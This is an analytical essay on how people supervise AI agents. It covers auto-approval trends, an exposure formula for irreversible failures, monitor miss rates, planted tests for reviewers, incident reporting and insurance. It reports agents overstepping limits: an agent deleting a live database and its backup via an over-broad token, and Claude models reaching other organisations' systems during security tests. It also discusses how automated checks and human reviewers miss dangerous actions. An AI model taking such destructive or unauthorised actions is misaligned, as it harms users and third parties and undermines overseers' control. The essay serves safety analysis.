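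In June 2026 Anthropic reported a separate measure of how much the AI decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. This autonomy differs from automation, since a request to translate a paragraph into French is directive but leaves the AI little to decide. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points more autonomy than conversations in chat and Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the same kind of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Better models don't explain the whole gap, since it was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used Sonnet.

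This is good evidence that the product affects how much people delegate. It can't extend the earlier series, though, because it compares products during one period and uses a different measure. Anthropic had also switched from sampling a single week to sampling continuously.

Even a consistent series would be a poor guide to risk, because it consists of shares. If directive use falls from 39% to 32% while conversations double from one million to two million, directive conversations rise from 390,000 to 640,000. The automation share also doesn't measure the stakes. A translated menu counts as automation, while a database migration that the user discussed with the AI step by step counts as augmentation. And someone who hands over a whole task may spend an hour afterwards checking the result in another program, where Anthropic can't see it.

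### Do people delegate more as they gain experience?

Experienced users seem to delegate less in chat. In the February 2026 sample, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand Claude a task with instructions, and more likely to work through it with Claude. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as assessed by Claude, and the gap was still 3 to 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for the task and other differences. The comparison leaves out everyone who tried Claude and gave up. Experienced users who wanted to delegate may also have moved to Claude Code.

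Claude Code users show the opposite pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that full auto-approval rises with experience, from about 20% of sessions to over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the work an agent does from a user's message until it stops.

Anthropic concludes that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it happens. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Claude Code also contributes to oversight by stopping to ask for clarification, which it does more than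 twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The same figures also fit the view that supervision shrinks. Users approve an action before it happens but usually interrupt after the agent has started, which is too late if the agent needs only nine seconds to delete a database, as at PocketOS. Stopping a dangerous action also isn't among the common reasons for interrupting, although some corrections may have prevented serious harm. According to Claude's own sorting of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users had already got enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

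The two trends may describe different people. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run on auto-approval and nobody interrupts them, while users interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions are equally long, the average interruption rate is 9%, even though the people who stopped approving actions have stopped supervising altogether.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as progress, and it may well be. But if a rise in interruptions and a fall in interventions can both be good signs, we can't tell from either count alone whether people are supervising well.

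Part of the rise in auto-approval may have little to do with trust. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings, and new users may not have changed them yet.

Users' permission settings suggest that supervision shrank. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users let the agent run any command without approval, and another 43% had exemptions that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. The share of users with an exemption, already about half, was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a kind of command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

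Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for prompts, and by August Anthropic put the rate at 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts refused by people who still saw them fell from 7% to 3%. Those people may have been reading the prompts less, or the agents may have been proposing better commands.

None of these settings shows what the agent could reach. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against skipping permission checks outside an isolated environment, so a user who skips them inside a sandbox is following that advice. The 25% figure would be a sign of good judgement if most of those sessions ran in sandboxes, but alarming if most ran on laptops with passwords to live databases.

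### Errors caught, by severity

To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know what share of an agent's mistakes users stop in time at each level of severity. Suppose there is one group of new users and two groups of experienced users, and each group faces 990 minor mistakes and 10 severe ones.

| | Minor mistakes caught | Severe mistakes caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
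| New users | 297 | 5 | 302 |
| Experienced group A | 198 | 8 | 206 |
| Experienced group B | 400 | 1 | 401 |

Group B intervenes most, so it would look the most vigilant in a count of interruptions, but it lets nine severe mistakes through. Group A intervenes less and has learned what to ignore. Anthropic's published counts can't show this difference. It would also help to know how often people interrupt sessions that run on auto-approval, and whether they do so before or after a mistake takes effect.

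Anthropic has published one comparison that uses severity. Among flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This suggests that fewer approvals can coincide with less severe harm, but only when something else does the checking. This comparison doesn't cover auto-approval with no checks, which the February study measured. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the true gap could be larger or smaller if the safety systems tended to flag different kinds of session in the two modes.

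### An exposure formula

The number of severe failures in the world depends on four things, of which the automation share is not one:

failures = actions × irreversible share × failure rate × share not caught

The relevant failure rate here is the one for irreversible actions. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through its public API and had Claude classify them, which gives a rough estimate of the irreversible share. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the sampled actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

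Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, a large share of jobs can include one. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, which would lower that figure. Nobody can check this from these data, because Anthropic can't link API calls into sessions.

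Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because it found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. More importantly, a person who is involved doesn't necessarily catch the mistake. If people reviewed 73% of actions and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones they reviewed, the rate for testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would catch about 10% of all dangerous actions. They would miss about 90%, not the 27% that someone would expect after mistaking the 73% for a catch rate.

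The other two factors have to be assumed. Suppose agents take a billion actions a month, and one in 10,000 of the irreversible ones is a harmful mistake. With 0.8% of actions irreversible and 90% of those mistakes uncaught, there would be 720 failures a month. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the earlier changes.

| Change | Actions a month | Irreversible | Failure rate | Not caught | Failures a month |
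|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 0.8% | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 720 |
| Failure rate falls tenfold | 1 billion | 0.8% | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 72 |
| Actions grow twentyfold | 20 billion | 0.8% | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1,440 |
| Irreversible share doubles | 20 billion | 1.6% | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 2,880 |
| A better check catches 89% | 20 billion | 1.6% | 1 in 100,000 | 11% | 352 |

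In the third row, agents are ten times as reliable as at the start but cause twice as many failures, because usage has grown twentyfold. Whether users notice depends on where that growth comes from. If there are twenty times as many users, each delegating as much as before, the typical user's risk has fallen to a tenth. If the same users each delegate twenty times as much, their risk has doubled.

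More generally, suppose people respond to a lower failure rate f by delegating more, so that actions grow in proportion to 1/fᵏ. Failures are then proportional to

f × 1/fᵏ = f¹⁻ᵏ

Better agents cause fewer failures in total if k is below 1 and more if k is above 1. In the example, k is about 1.3, because 10 to the power of 1.3 is about 20. Nobody has measured k for AI agents, and use can grow for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as price. It can grow quickly, as when the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

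Multiplying averages can also underestimate the total. In the API sample, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. If agents also make more mistakes on complex tasks, the mistakes are concentrated in the tasks where people are least often involved.

Irreversible failures can be minor. For example, most emails that can't be unsent do little harm. The formula also gives only an average, so it doesn't distinguish between 720 failures that occur one at a time and 720 that occur on the same afternoon because of a shared flaw.

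### Why have there been so few disasters?

One possible reason is that agents have had few chances to cause one. Under the starting assumptions above, but with only 10 million actions a month, agents would cause about seven failures a month. If journalists reported one in 100 of those, the public would read about a case roughly every 14 months. At a billion actions a month, the same agents would produce seven reported cases a month. The public might well conclude that agents had suddenly become dangerous, even though only the number of actions had changed.

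The February study suggests that exposure to agent risks was still low in early 2026. Software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions on the public API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Code is unusually easy to test before anyone depends on it, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic expects agents to take on riskier work as they spread to these fields.

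The sample could easily have missed the riskiest uses because, to protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out kinds of action that only a few customers carry out. Anthropic also can't tell real actions from simulated ones, which exaggerates the danger, and it believes that many of the riskiest-looking clusters were security tests.

An incident rate also depends on which cases count as opportunities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one per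 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four in total, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts offered little opportunity for such an incident. The first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and which Anthropic found only in August.

Limited capability could also explain why severe failures have been rare. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour can't carry out a long, damaging plan, even if nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses risks including catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low" in August 2026, up from "very low" in the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

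The evaluation group METR reviewed this assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and concerned catastrophes far worse than a lost database. But the same reasoning applies to smaller failures. If agents have caused little harm because they couldn't do much, harm will stay low only while their capabilities remain limited.

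The same risk report gives two more reasons not to infer safety from an absence of visible problems. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic disclosed in the report that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely in customers' use of its models than in its own use, so figures on how customers use Claude would give little warning of the misalignment risk that Anthropic takes most seriously.

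### What a time horizon leaves out

METR also measures how fast models are becoming more capable. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a safety argument that relies on limited capability needs to be renewed often.

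Progress is slower on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Deciding whether an unusual action is acceptable may require similar judgement, so agents could learn to do much longer jobs before they get much better at recognising when to stop.

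A 50% success rate is a sensible basis for comparing models, but it doesn't measure failures that happen once in thousands of tasks. Suppose an agent has a 27-hour horizon and is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task's length. Its success rate on a task of t hours is 0.5 to the power of t/27. It would fail on about 2.5% of one-hour tasks, and its failure rate would fall to 1 in 10,000 only on tasks that take a person 14 seconds. Real agents don't fail this evenly, so the calculation mainly shows how far a 50% success rate is from the reliability that a live database needs.

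Time horizons also count all failures the same, whether the agent gives up and explains why or wipes the disk. Two agents with the same horizon could differ as much as system A and system B did, and a model could double its horizon while becoming more dangerous on the tasks it fails.

People also let agents work for less time than these horizons might suggest. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in 1,000 lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic's claim of a "deployment overhang" rests partly on this gap. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model may finish the same work much faster. METR's tests also have no real consequences, so users may still be right to give little autonomy to a model that succeeds half the time in them.

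The longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product mattered as well as the models' capability. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, when many new users arrived.

### Which figures move first?

A leading indicator changes before severe failures become common, and a lagging one changes afterwards. The table lists the main candidate indicators from earliest to latest.

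| Indicator | When it should move | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Before people delegate longer jobs | Harmless and harmful failures count the same |
| Permissions and access that users grant | Before agents use them | A sandbox can make broad permissions safe |
| Irreversible actions on live systems | As exposure grows | Simulated actions can look real |
| Blocked actions and near misses | Together with failures | Better detection raises the count |
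| Incidents, insurance claims and lawsuits | Months or years after the failure | Silence, publicity and undiscovered harm |

The third row would be the most useful, because it combines two factors of the exposure formula. Anthropic has published the irreversible share for one period, but that isn't enough to show a trend or the total. Near misses are the best early sign of the failure rate. At Gusto, one of the companies that uses auto mode, the automated check blocked something in about 10% of sessions. That figure could fall because the agent improved or because the check got worse, so interpreting a fall requires independent tests of the check.

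Even an early indicator can be hard to act on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had stopped distinguishing between models because the models did too well on them.

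A change to a product's default settings can suddenly make a series of usage figures meaningless. Until August 2026, Claude Code users who stopped approving each action had usually chosen to. Once Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans, new users could start without approval prompts even if they hadn't chosen to. If researchers repeated the February study, the difference between new and experienced users might disappear even if nobody's trust had changed.

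The approval rate would change meaning too. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so many of the remaining prompts would come from sessions in which something had already looked wrong. If users approved only 80% of those prompts, the drop from the earlier 97% wouldn't show that they had become more careful. Counts of permission rules would mislead in the opposite direction, because auto mode ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings files, where a survey would still count them.

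Appel and colleagues could measure the break in their series because they sorted the August conversations with both the old model and the new one. For a change in a default setting, the equivalent would be to leave some randomly chosen users on the old setting for a few months. Users who pinned the old setting themselves would not be a suitable comparison group, because they cared enough about the setting to choose it.

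## What would make trust respond to rare severe failures?

Better usage figures would help researchers see a risk growing, but the programmer with the auto-approval switch may never look at them. A remedy for misplaced trust has to limit what the programmer's agent can destroy, or help people notice and learn about failures they would otherwise miss.

### Limiting the worst outcome

Someone who saves $20 a task needs about 15,000 clean tasks before their record alone justifies risking a $100,000 loss. If a separate backup cuts the loss to $2,000, 300 clean tasks are enough, or three weeks' work at 20 tasks a day. The agent fails as often as before, but the user can now judge from experience whether it is worth using. The main advantage of limiting the damage is that it works even if people still learn about rare events as badly as they do in the lottery experiments.

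The limits should depend on whether someone can undo the action. Claude Code partly follows this principle. According to Anthropic, in auto mode the agent can edit files inside the user's project without review, because the user can inspect the changes later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. That reasoning doesn't extend to changing a live database or sending an email.

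A backup helps only if the agent can't destroy it too. Suppose an agent deletes a database once in 2,000 tasks, and 1 in 100 attempts to restore the backup fails. If the two failures are independent, the user permanently loses data once in 200,000 tasks. If the agent's password also lets it delete the backup, as the token at PocketOS did, the rate could still be 1 in 2,000. The owner also needs to practise restoring the data, because a lack of past failures is even weaker evidence of reliability for an untested backup than for the agent.

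Staged release limits damage by starting small. A company can apply an agent's change to 1% of its customer records and wait a day before changing the rest. If a fault that would have caused a $100,000 loss shows up within that day, the loss is about $1,000 instead. Developers can also release new models to a small group before everyone else. If 100 users each try a new version on 20 tasks a day, they complete 6,000 tasks in three days, which gives them a 95% chance of encountering a failure that happens once in 2,000 tasks. But staged release does little about damage that stays hidden for months, such as a leaked file.

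All these limits take time and make the agent less convenient to use. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Suppose a sandbox prevents every severe failure but also rules out one task in ten, so that over 10,000 tasks the user gives up $20,000 in savings. The sandbox is well worth having if the agent would otherwise cause a $100,000 loss once in 2,000 tasks, because it then avoids $500,000 of damage on average. If such losses happen only once in 100,000 tasks, the average damage avoided falls to $10,000, which is less than the user gives up.

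Users also have to know the worst possible outcome. PocketOS had not knowingly given its agent the power to delete anything. A company that sets limits based on the assigned task will miss such cases, so it should set them based on what each password and token allows.

### Saving attention for consequential decisions

An agent's work sometimes requires irreversible actions, and a person can review these carefully if there are few enough. In Anthropic's sample of agents' actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 20,000 actions would include 160 irreversible ones. If ten of the 20,000 are dangerous and all ten are irreversible, a reviewer who checks only the irreversible actions will see one dangerous action in every 16, instead of one in 2,000. Spending two minutes on each of the 160 takes about five hours, while spending five seconds on each of the 20,000 takes about 28. The reviewer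 should miss fewer dangerous actions because they have more time for each one and because dangerous actions are less rare among those they check.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose something similar for AI developers that use agents in their own research. Each company would list the decisions that only people may authorise, such as large training runs, and report any case where an agent made such a decision.

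Some evidence suggests that people take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

The difference alone doesn't prove better judgement, because a plan contains many actions. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each action, they would reject a plan of 16 actions

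1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of the time without paying any more attention than usual. People also reject plans for reasons that have nothing to do with danger, such as preferring a different design. And the agent's plans may simply be worse than its commands.

A reviewer who rejects many plans may still be poor at judging which are dangerous. Suppose two people each read 100 plans, ten of them dangerous, and each rejects 39. One rejects nine dangerous plans and 30 safe ones. The other rejects plans roughly at random, and so stops only about four of the dangerous ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which plans were dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest giving reviewers some proposals with deliberate flaws and counting how many they reject.

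Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, and a plan for that task would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume. The agent has to stop and ask again when it reaches an irreversible step, so somebody must be available to answer.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can be too slow even when everyone reacts quickly. The damage at PocketOS took nine seconds. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

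A shared flaw could also overwhelm the reviewers. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents a week, and people read about 50 of them. At that pace, 5,000 flags from one incident would take nearly two years to read. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it, which is the position of a reviewer with a two-year backlog.

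### Automated review

An automated check addresses the decline in attention most directly because it isn't subject to fatigue. In the experiment where testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's check, auto mode, caught 89%. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

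Evidence from real work also supports this, but it is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The sessions were from May and June 2026, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

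The selection matters because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones, of which 63 contained serious harm. If the systems also flagged 1,000 automated sessions, 24 of those contained serious harm, and automated review was much safer. But if they flagged 3,000, perhaps because automated sessions ran longer and contained more to flag, 72 contained serious harm, and automated review was slightly worse. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers of flagged sessions, so either is possible. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show how risky an ordinary session is.

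An earlier test measured the check's miss rate more directly. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The cases came from Anthropic's staff, who had either refused the action or flagged it afterwards. The sample excludes cases that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate may be higher. With only 52 cases, the uncertainty from chance alone spans roughly 9% to 30%.

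That range is too wide to settle whether system B, the agent that deletes a $500,000 database once in 10,000 tasks, is worth using. If the check is free and misses 17% of the deletions, the user gains about $12,000 over 10,000 tasks. At a miss rate of 9% the user gains about $52,000, but at 30% the user loses about $53,000. With a good backup and no check, the same user would gain about $92,000.

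Anthropic called the check a substantial improvement for people who had switched off approvals, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every action carefully. Apollo Research, the AI safety company where Pistillo and colleagues work, spent two weeks testing the check against deliberately difficult attacks. Anthropic has since changed the check, and the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were harder than ordinary mistakes, so the 7% isn't comparable with the 17%.

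Automated review sometimes interrupts users unnecessarily. In March it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Less obviously, everyone who relies on the same check may be exposed to the same misses. Suppose a faulty update leads agents to propose the same dangerous command to 10,000 users on one day. The table compares users who review the command independently with a single check that makes the same decision for all of them.

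| Who reviews the command | Average number of losses | Losses on a bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Users who each catch 13.6% | 8,640 | About 8,700 |
| Users who each catch 80% | 2,000 | About 2,100 |
| One check that misses 17% of such commands | 1,700 | 10,000 |

On average, the check lets through far fewer losses than inattentive users do, and at worst it lets through only slightly more than they normally do. The objection to shared misses is much stronger if the check replaces careful people, because it then lowers average losses slightly but lets all 10,000 through about one time in six. Real cases would be less extreme, since the check may give different results in different sessions, and a deceptive command could fool many careful people too.

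Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for using imperfect AI reviewers alongside people rather than replacing people with them. If a person catches 80% of hazards, an AI catches 70%, and their errors are independent, only 6% of hazards get past both. If their misses had a correlation of 0.4, about 13% would. Radpour also recognises that people may defer to the AI, which would make their errors more alike. Using two reviewers therefore helps most when the person decides before seeing the AI's verdict, which is also the most time-consuming way to do it.

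### Planting test failures

A user who never encounters a dangerous command can't find out whether they would notice one. Airport screeners have the same problem with bombs, so many airports use threat image projection, software that adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and they learn at once whether the threat was planted. The planted images make targets less rare, give screeners feedback and let the airport score each screener. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules many airports retrain screeners who score too low.

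Screeners' scores on planted images do help predict whether they will find real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

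The scores also overstated how well screeners detected threats. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. This may be partly because planted images can look wrong. From 51 screeners' ratings of 600 planted images, Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that about a third of such images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Likewise, if planted commands looked absurd, a programmer's score on them would overstate how well the programmer reads other commands.

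Judging one person also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but that decisions with consequences for an individual needed more. If one prompt in 50 is a test, a programmer who sees 50 prompts a day needs 100 working days to reach 100 tests. A company that only wants its average miss rate can get it much sooner by pooling all its staff's results.

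Measuring attention is easier than improving it. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked young adults to search images for targets that resembled tumours. In one condition, two people examined every image, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person examined each image but also saw many planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With planting, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They had mostly become more willing to report a target, with no convincing sign that they were better at distinguishing targets. Chen and Howe therefore didn't recommend a clinical trial.

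When failures are severe, it may be enough to make users more willing to refuse commands, even if they also refuse more safe ones. Suppose that ten of 20,000 commands are dangerous, and that planted tests lead a user to catch six of them instead of two, but also to refuse 1,000 safe commands instead of 200. At $5 each, the 800 extra refusals cost $4,000. If each dangerous command would do $100,000 of damage, the four extra catches save $400,000. False alarms matter more in medicine, where one can lead to a needless biopsy.

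The tests would have to resemble the real danger, though. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which showing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help people spot a gun that appeared in 1%. Frequently seeing one kind of tool did help people find a rarer tool. By analogy, planted deletion commands might not prepare a user to notice a leaked password. The benefit may also fade, since it lasts only a few dozen images after a burst of frequent targets.

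According to Pistillo and colleagues, no AI company has published a test of this kind on the people who review its internal agents. They point out that US regulators already require similar tests in clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results only the examiner knows. They also warn that people who suspect a test may look more carefully than usual. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system has confirmed that its image contains no planted threat.

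### Pooling incident reports

Suppose 10,000 people each give 500 tasks to an agent that fails severely once in 2,000. Most of them will have no severe failures, but together they will have about 2,500 in five million tasks. An analyst could use those cases to estimate the failure rate to within about 4% of its true value. Pooling records therefore makes up for the limits of individual records better than any other remedy, at least when failures are mostly independent.

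But the analyst also needs to know the number of tasks and how many failures go unreported. If users report one failure in ten, the pool contains 250, and the apparent rate is 1 in 20,000. A user who breaks even at 1 in 5,000 would conclude that the agent was safe, but its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, more than twice the break-even rate. Ibrahim and colleagues lacked the number of tasks when they used three language models to search 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database for people relying too much on AI. Such cases had risen over the years but remained a fairly steady share of all incidents. People may have become more careless, or there may only have been more people using AI.

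Aviation shows how to get people to report failures. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can confidentially report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names. The regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation that somebody reports within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The reports reveal hazards before anyone has died. Because they're voluntary, they can't give a failure rate, even though airlines know how many flights they operate.

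The AI reporting rules in force in 2026 are meant for much larger events than the deletion of PocketOS's database, and they rely mainly on developers to report them. California's frontier AI law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

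Members of the public can also file reports through the state's confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Confidentiality may encourage people to come forward, but it limits what others can learn. The state is only required to publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2027. The summary could reveal a trend, but it would come too late to warn a company about a flaw that had just destroyed another company's data.

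In Europe, providers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice. Those that do must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on severity (Jones Day, 2025). The broader duties for high-risk systems, which include incident reporting (Pinsent Masons, *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*), have not yet begun. Lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for many systems, and to August 2028 for systems in products that already have their own safety rules (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

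The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This is weaker protection than American pilots get, because a company that reports may still face a penalty. Neither the Californian law nor the European code collects reports of the ordinary near misses that would show a small business what to fix.

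Developers could fill some of this gap because they can count tasks and blocked actions across all their users. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system instead of correcting individual outputs. But developers may not know whether a user later recovered the data, and they have little reason to publish poor results. Collecting the details also reduces privacy, since a useful report may have to describe a company's passwords and systems.

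### Liability and insurance

Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular bill. For example, a user might save $20 on each of 5,000 tasks a year by delegating them to an agent that causes a $100,000 loss once in 2,000 tasks. An insurer would have to charge at least the expected loss of $250,000 a year, and the user would see immediately that the $100,000 saving wasn't worth it. If a backup cut each loss to $2,000, the premium could fall to about $5,000, which would give the user a reason to install the backup before ever experiencing a failure.

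To set such prices, the insurer needs the same pooled records as everyone else, and they must cover the current model. Insurance also gives users less reason to accept the inconvenience of reading commands, because a policy that pays for everything covers the losses that reading them would prevent. Insurers therefore usually make customers pay part of each claim.

Liability makes people account for losses that fall on others, such as the car rental firms that used PocketOS. It works best when it falls on whoever can easily prevent the harm, who may not be the user. Railway could protect all its customers by adding a 48-hour delay to deletions, whereas each customer would have had to discover the danger first. But when an agent, its developer, a hosting company and a user's stray token all contribute to one loss, a court may need years to divide the blame.

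Losses that happen together are hard to insure even if everybody knows the odds. Take the million users whose failures all had a single cause. Each user's expected loss was only $10 a year, but the insurer must have $100 billion available to pay all the claims at once. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is $5 billion a year, or $5,000 per customer, which hardly anyone would pay to cover an expected loss of $10.

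A smaller cluster of losses is affordable to insure. If the shared flaw would harm only one customer in 1,000, the insurer needs $100 million, and the same 5% comes to $5 per customer. So insurers can price some losses that arrive together if they know how many customers one flaw could affect. That number depends on which models, hosting companies and automated checks the customers share, and insurers often can't see this.

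When insurers can't, they limit the cover or exclude widespread failures, as Chubb does, which leaves customers without insurance in the year they need it most. Liability has a similar limit. A developer worth $50 billion can't pay $100 billion in damages, so the $50 billion it can't pay gives it no further reason to be careful.

Governments sometimes step in when insurers stop covering a risk. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 the US Congress committed the government to sharing very large losses. A government can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over many years, which an insurer can't easily do. If it offered the same guarantee for AI without charging more to companies whose agents can delete company backups, it would be subsidizing those companies for leaving the risk in place.
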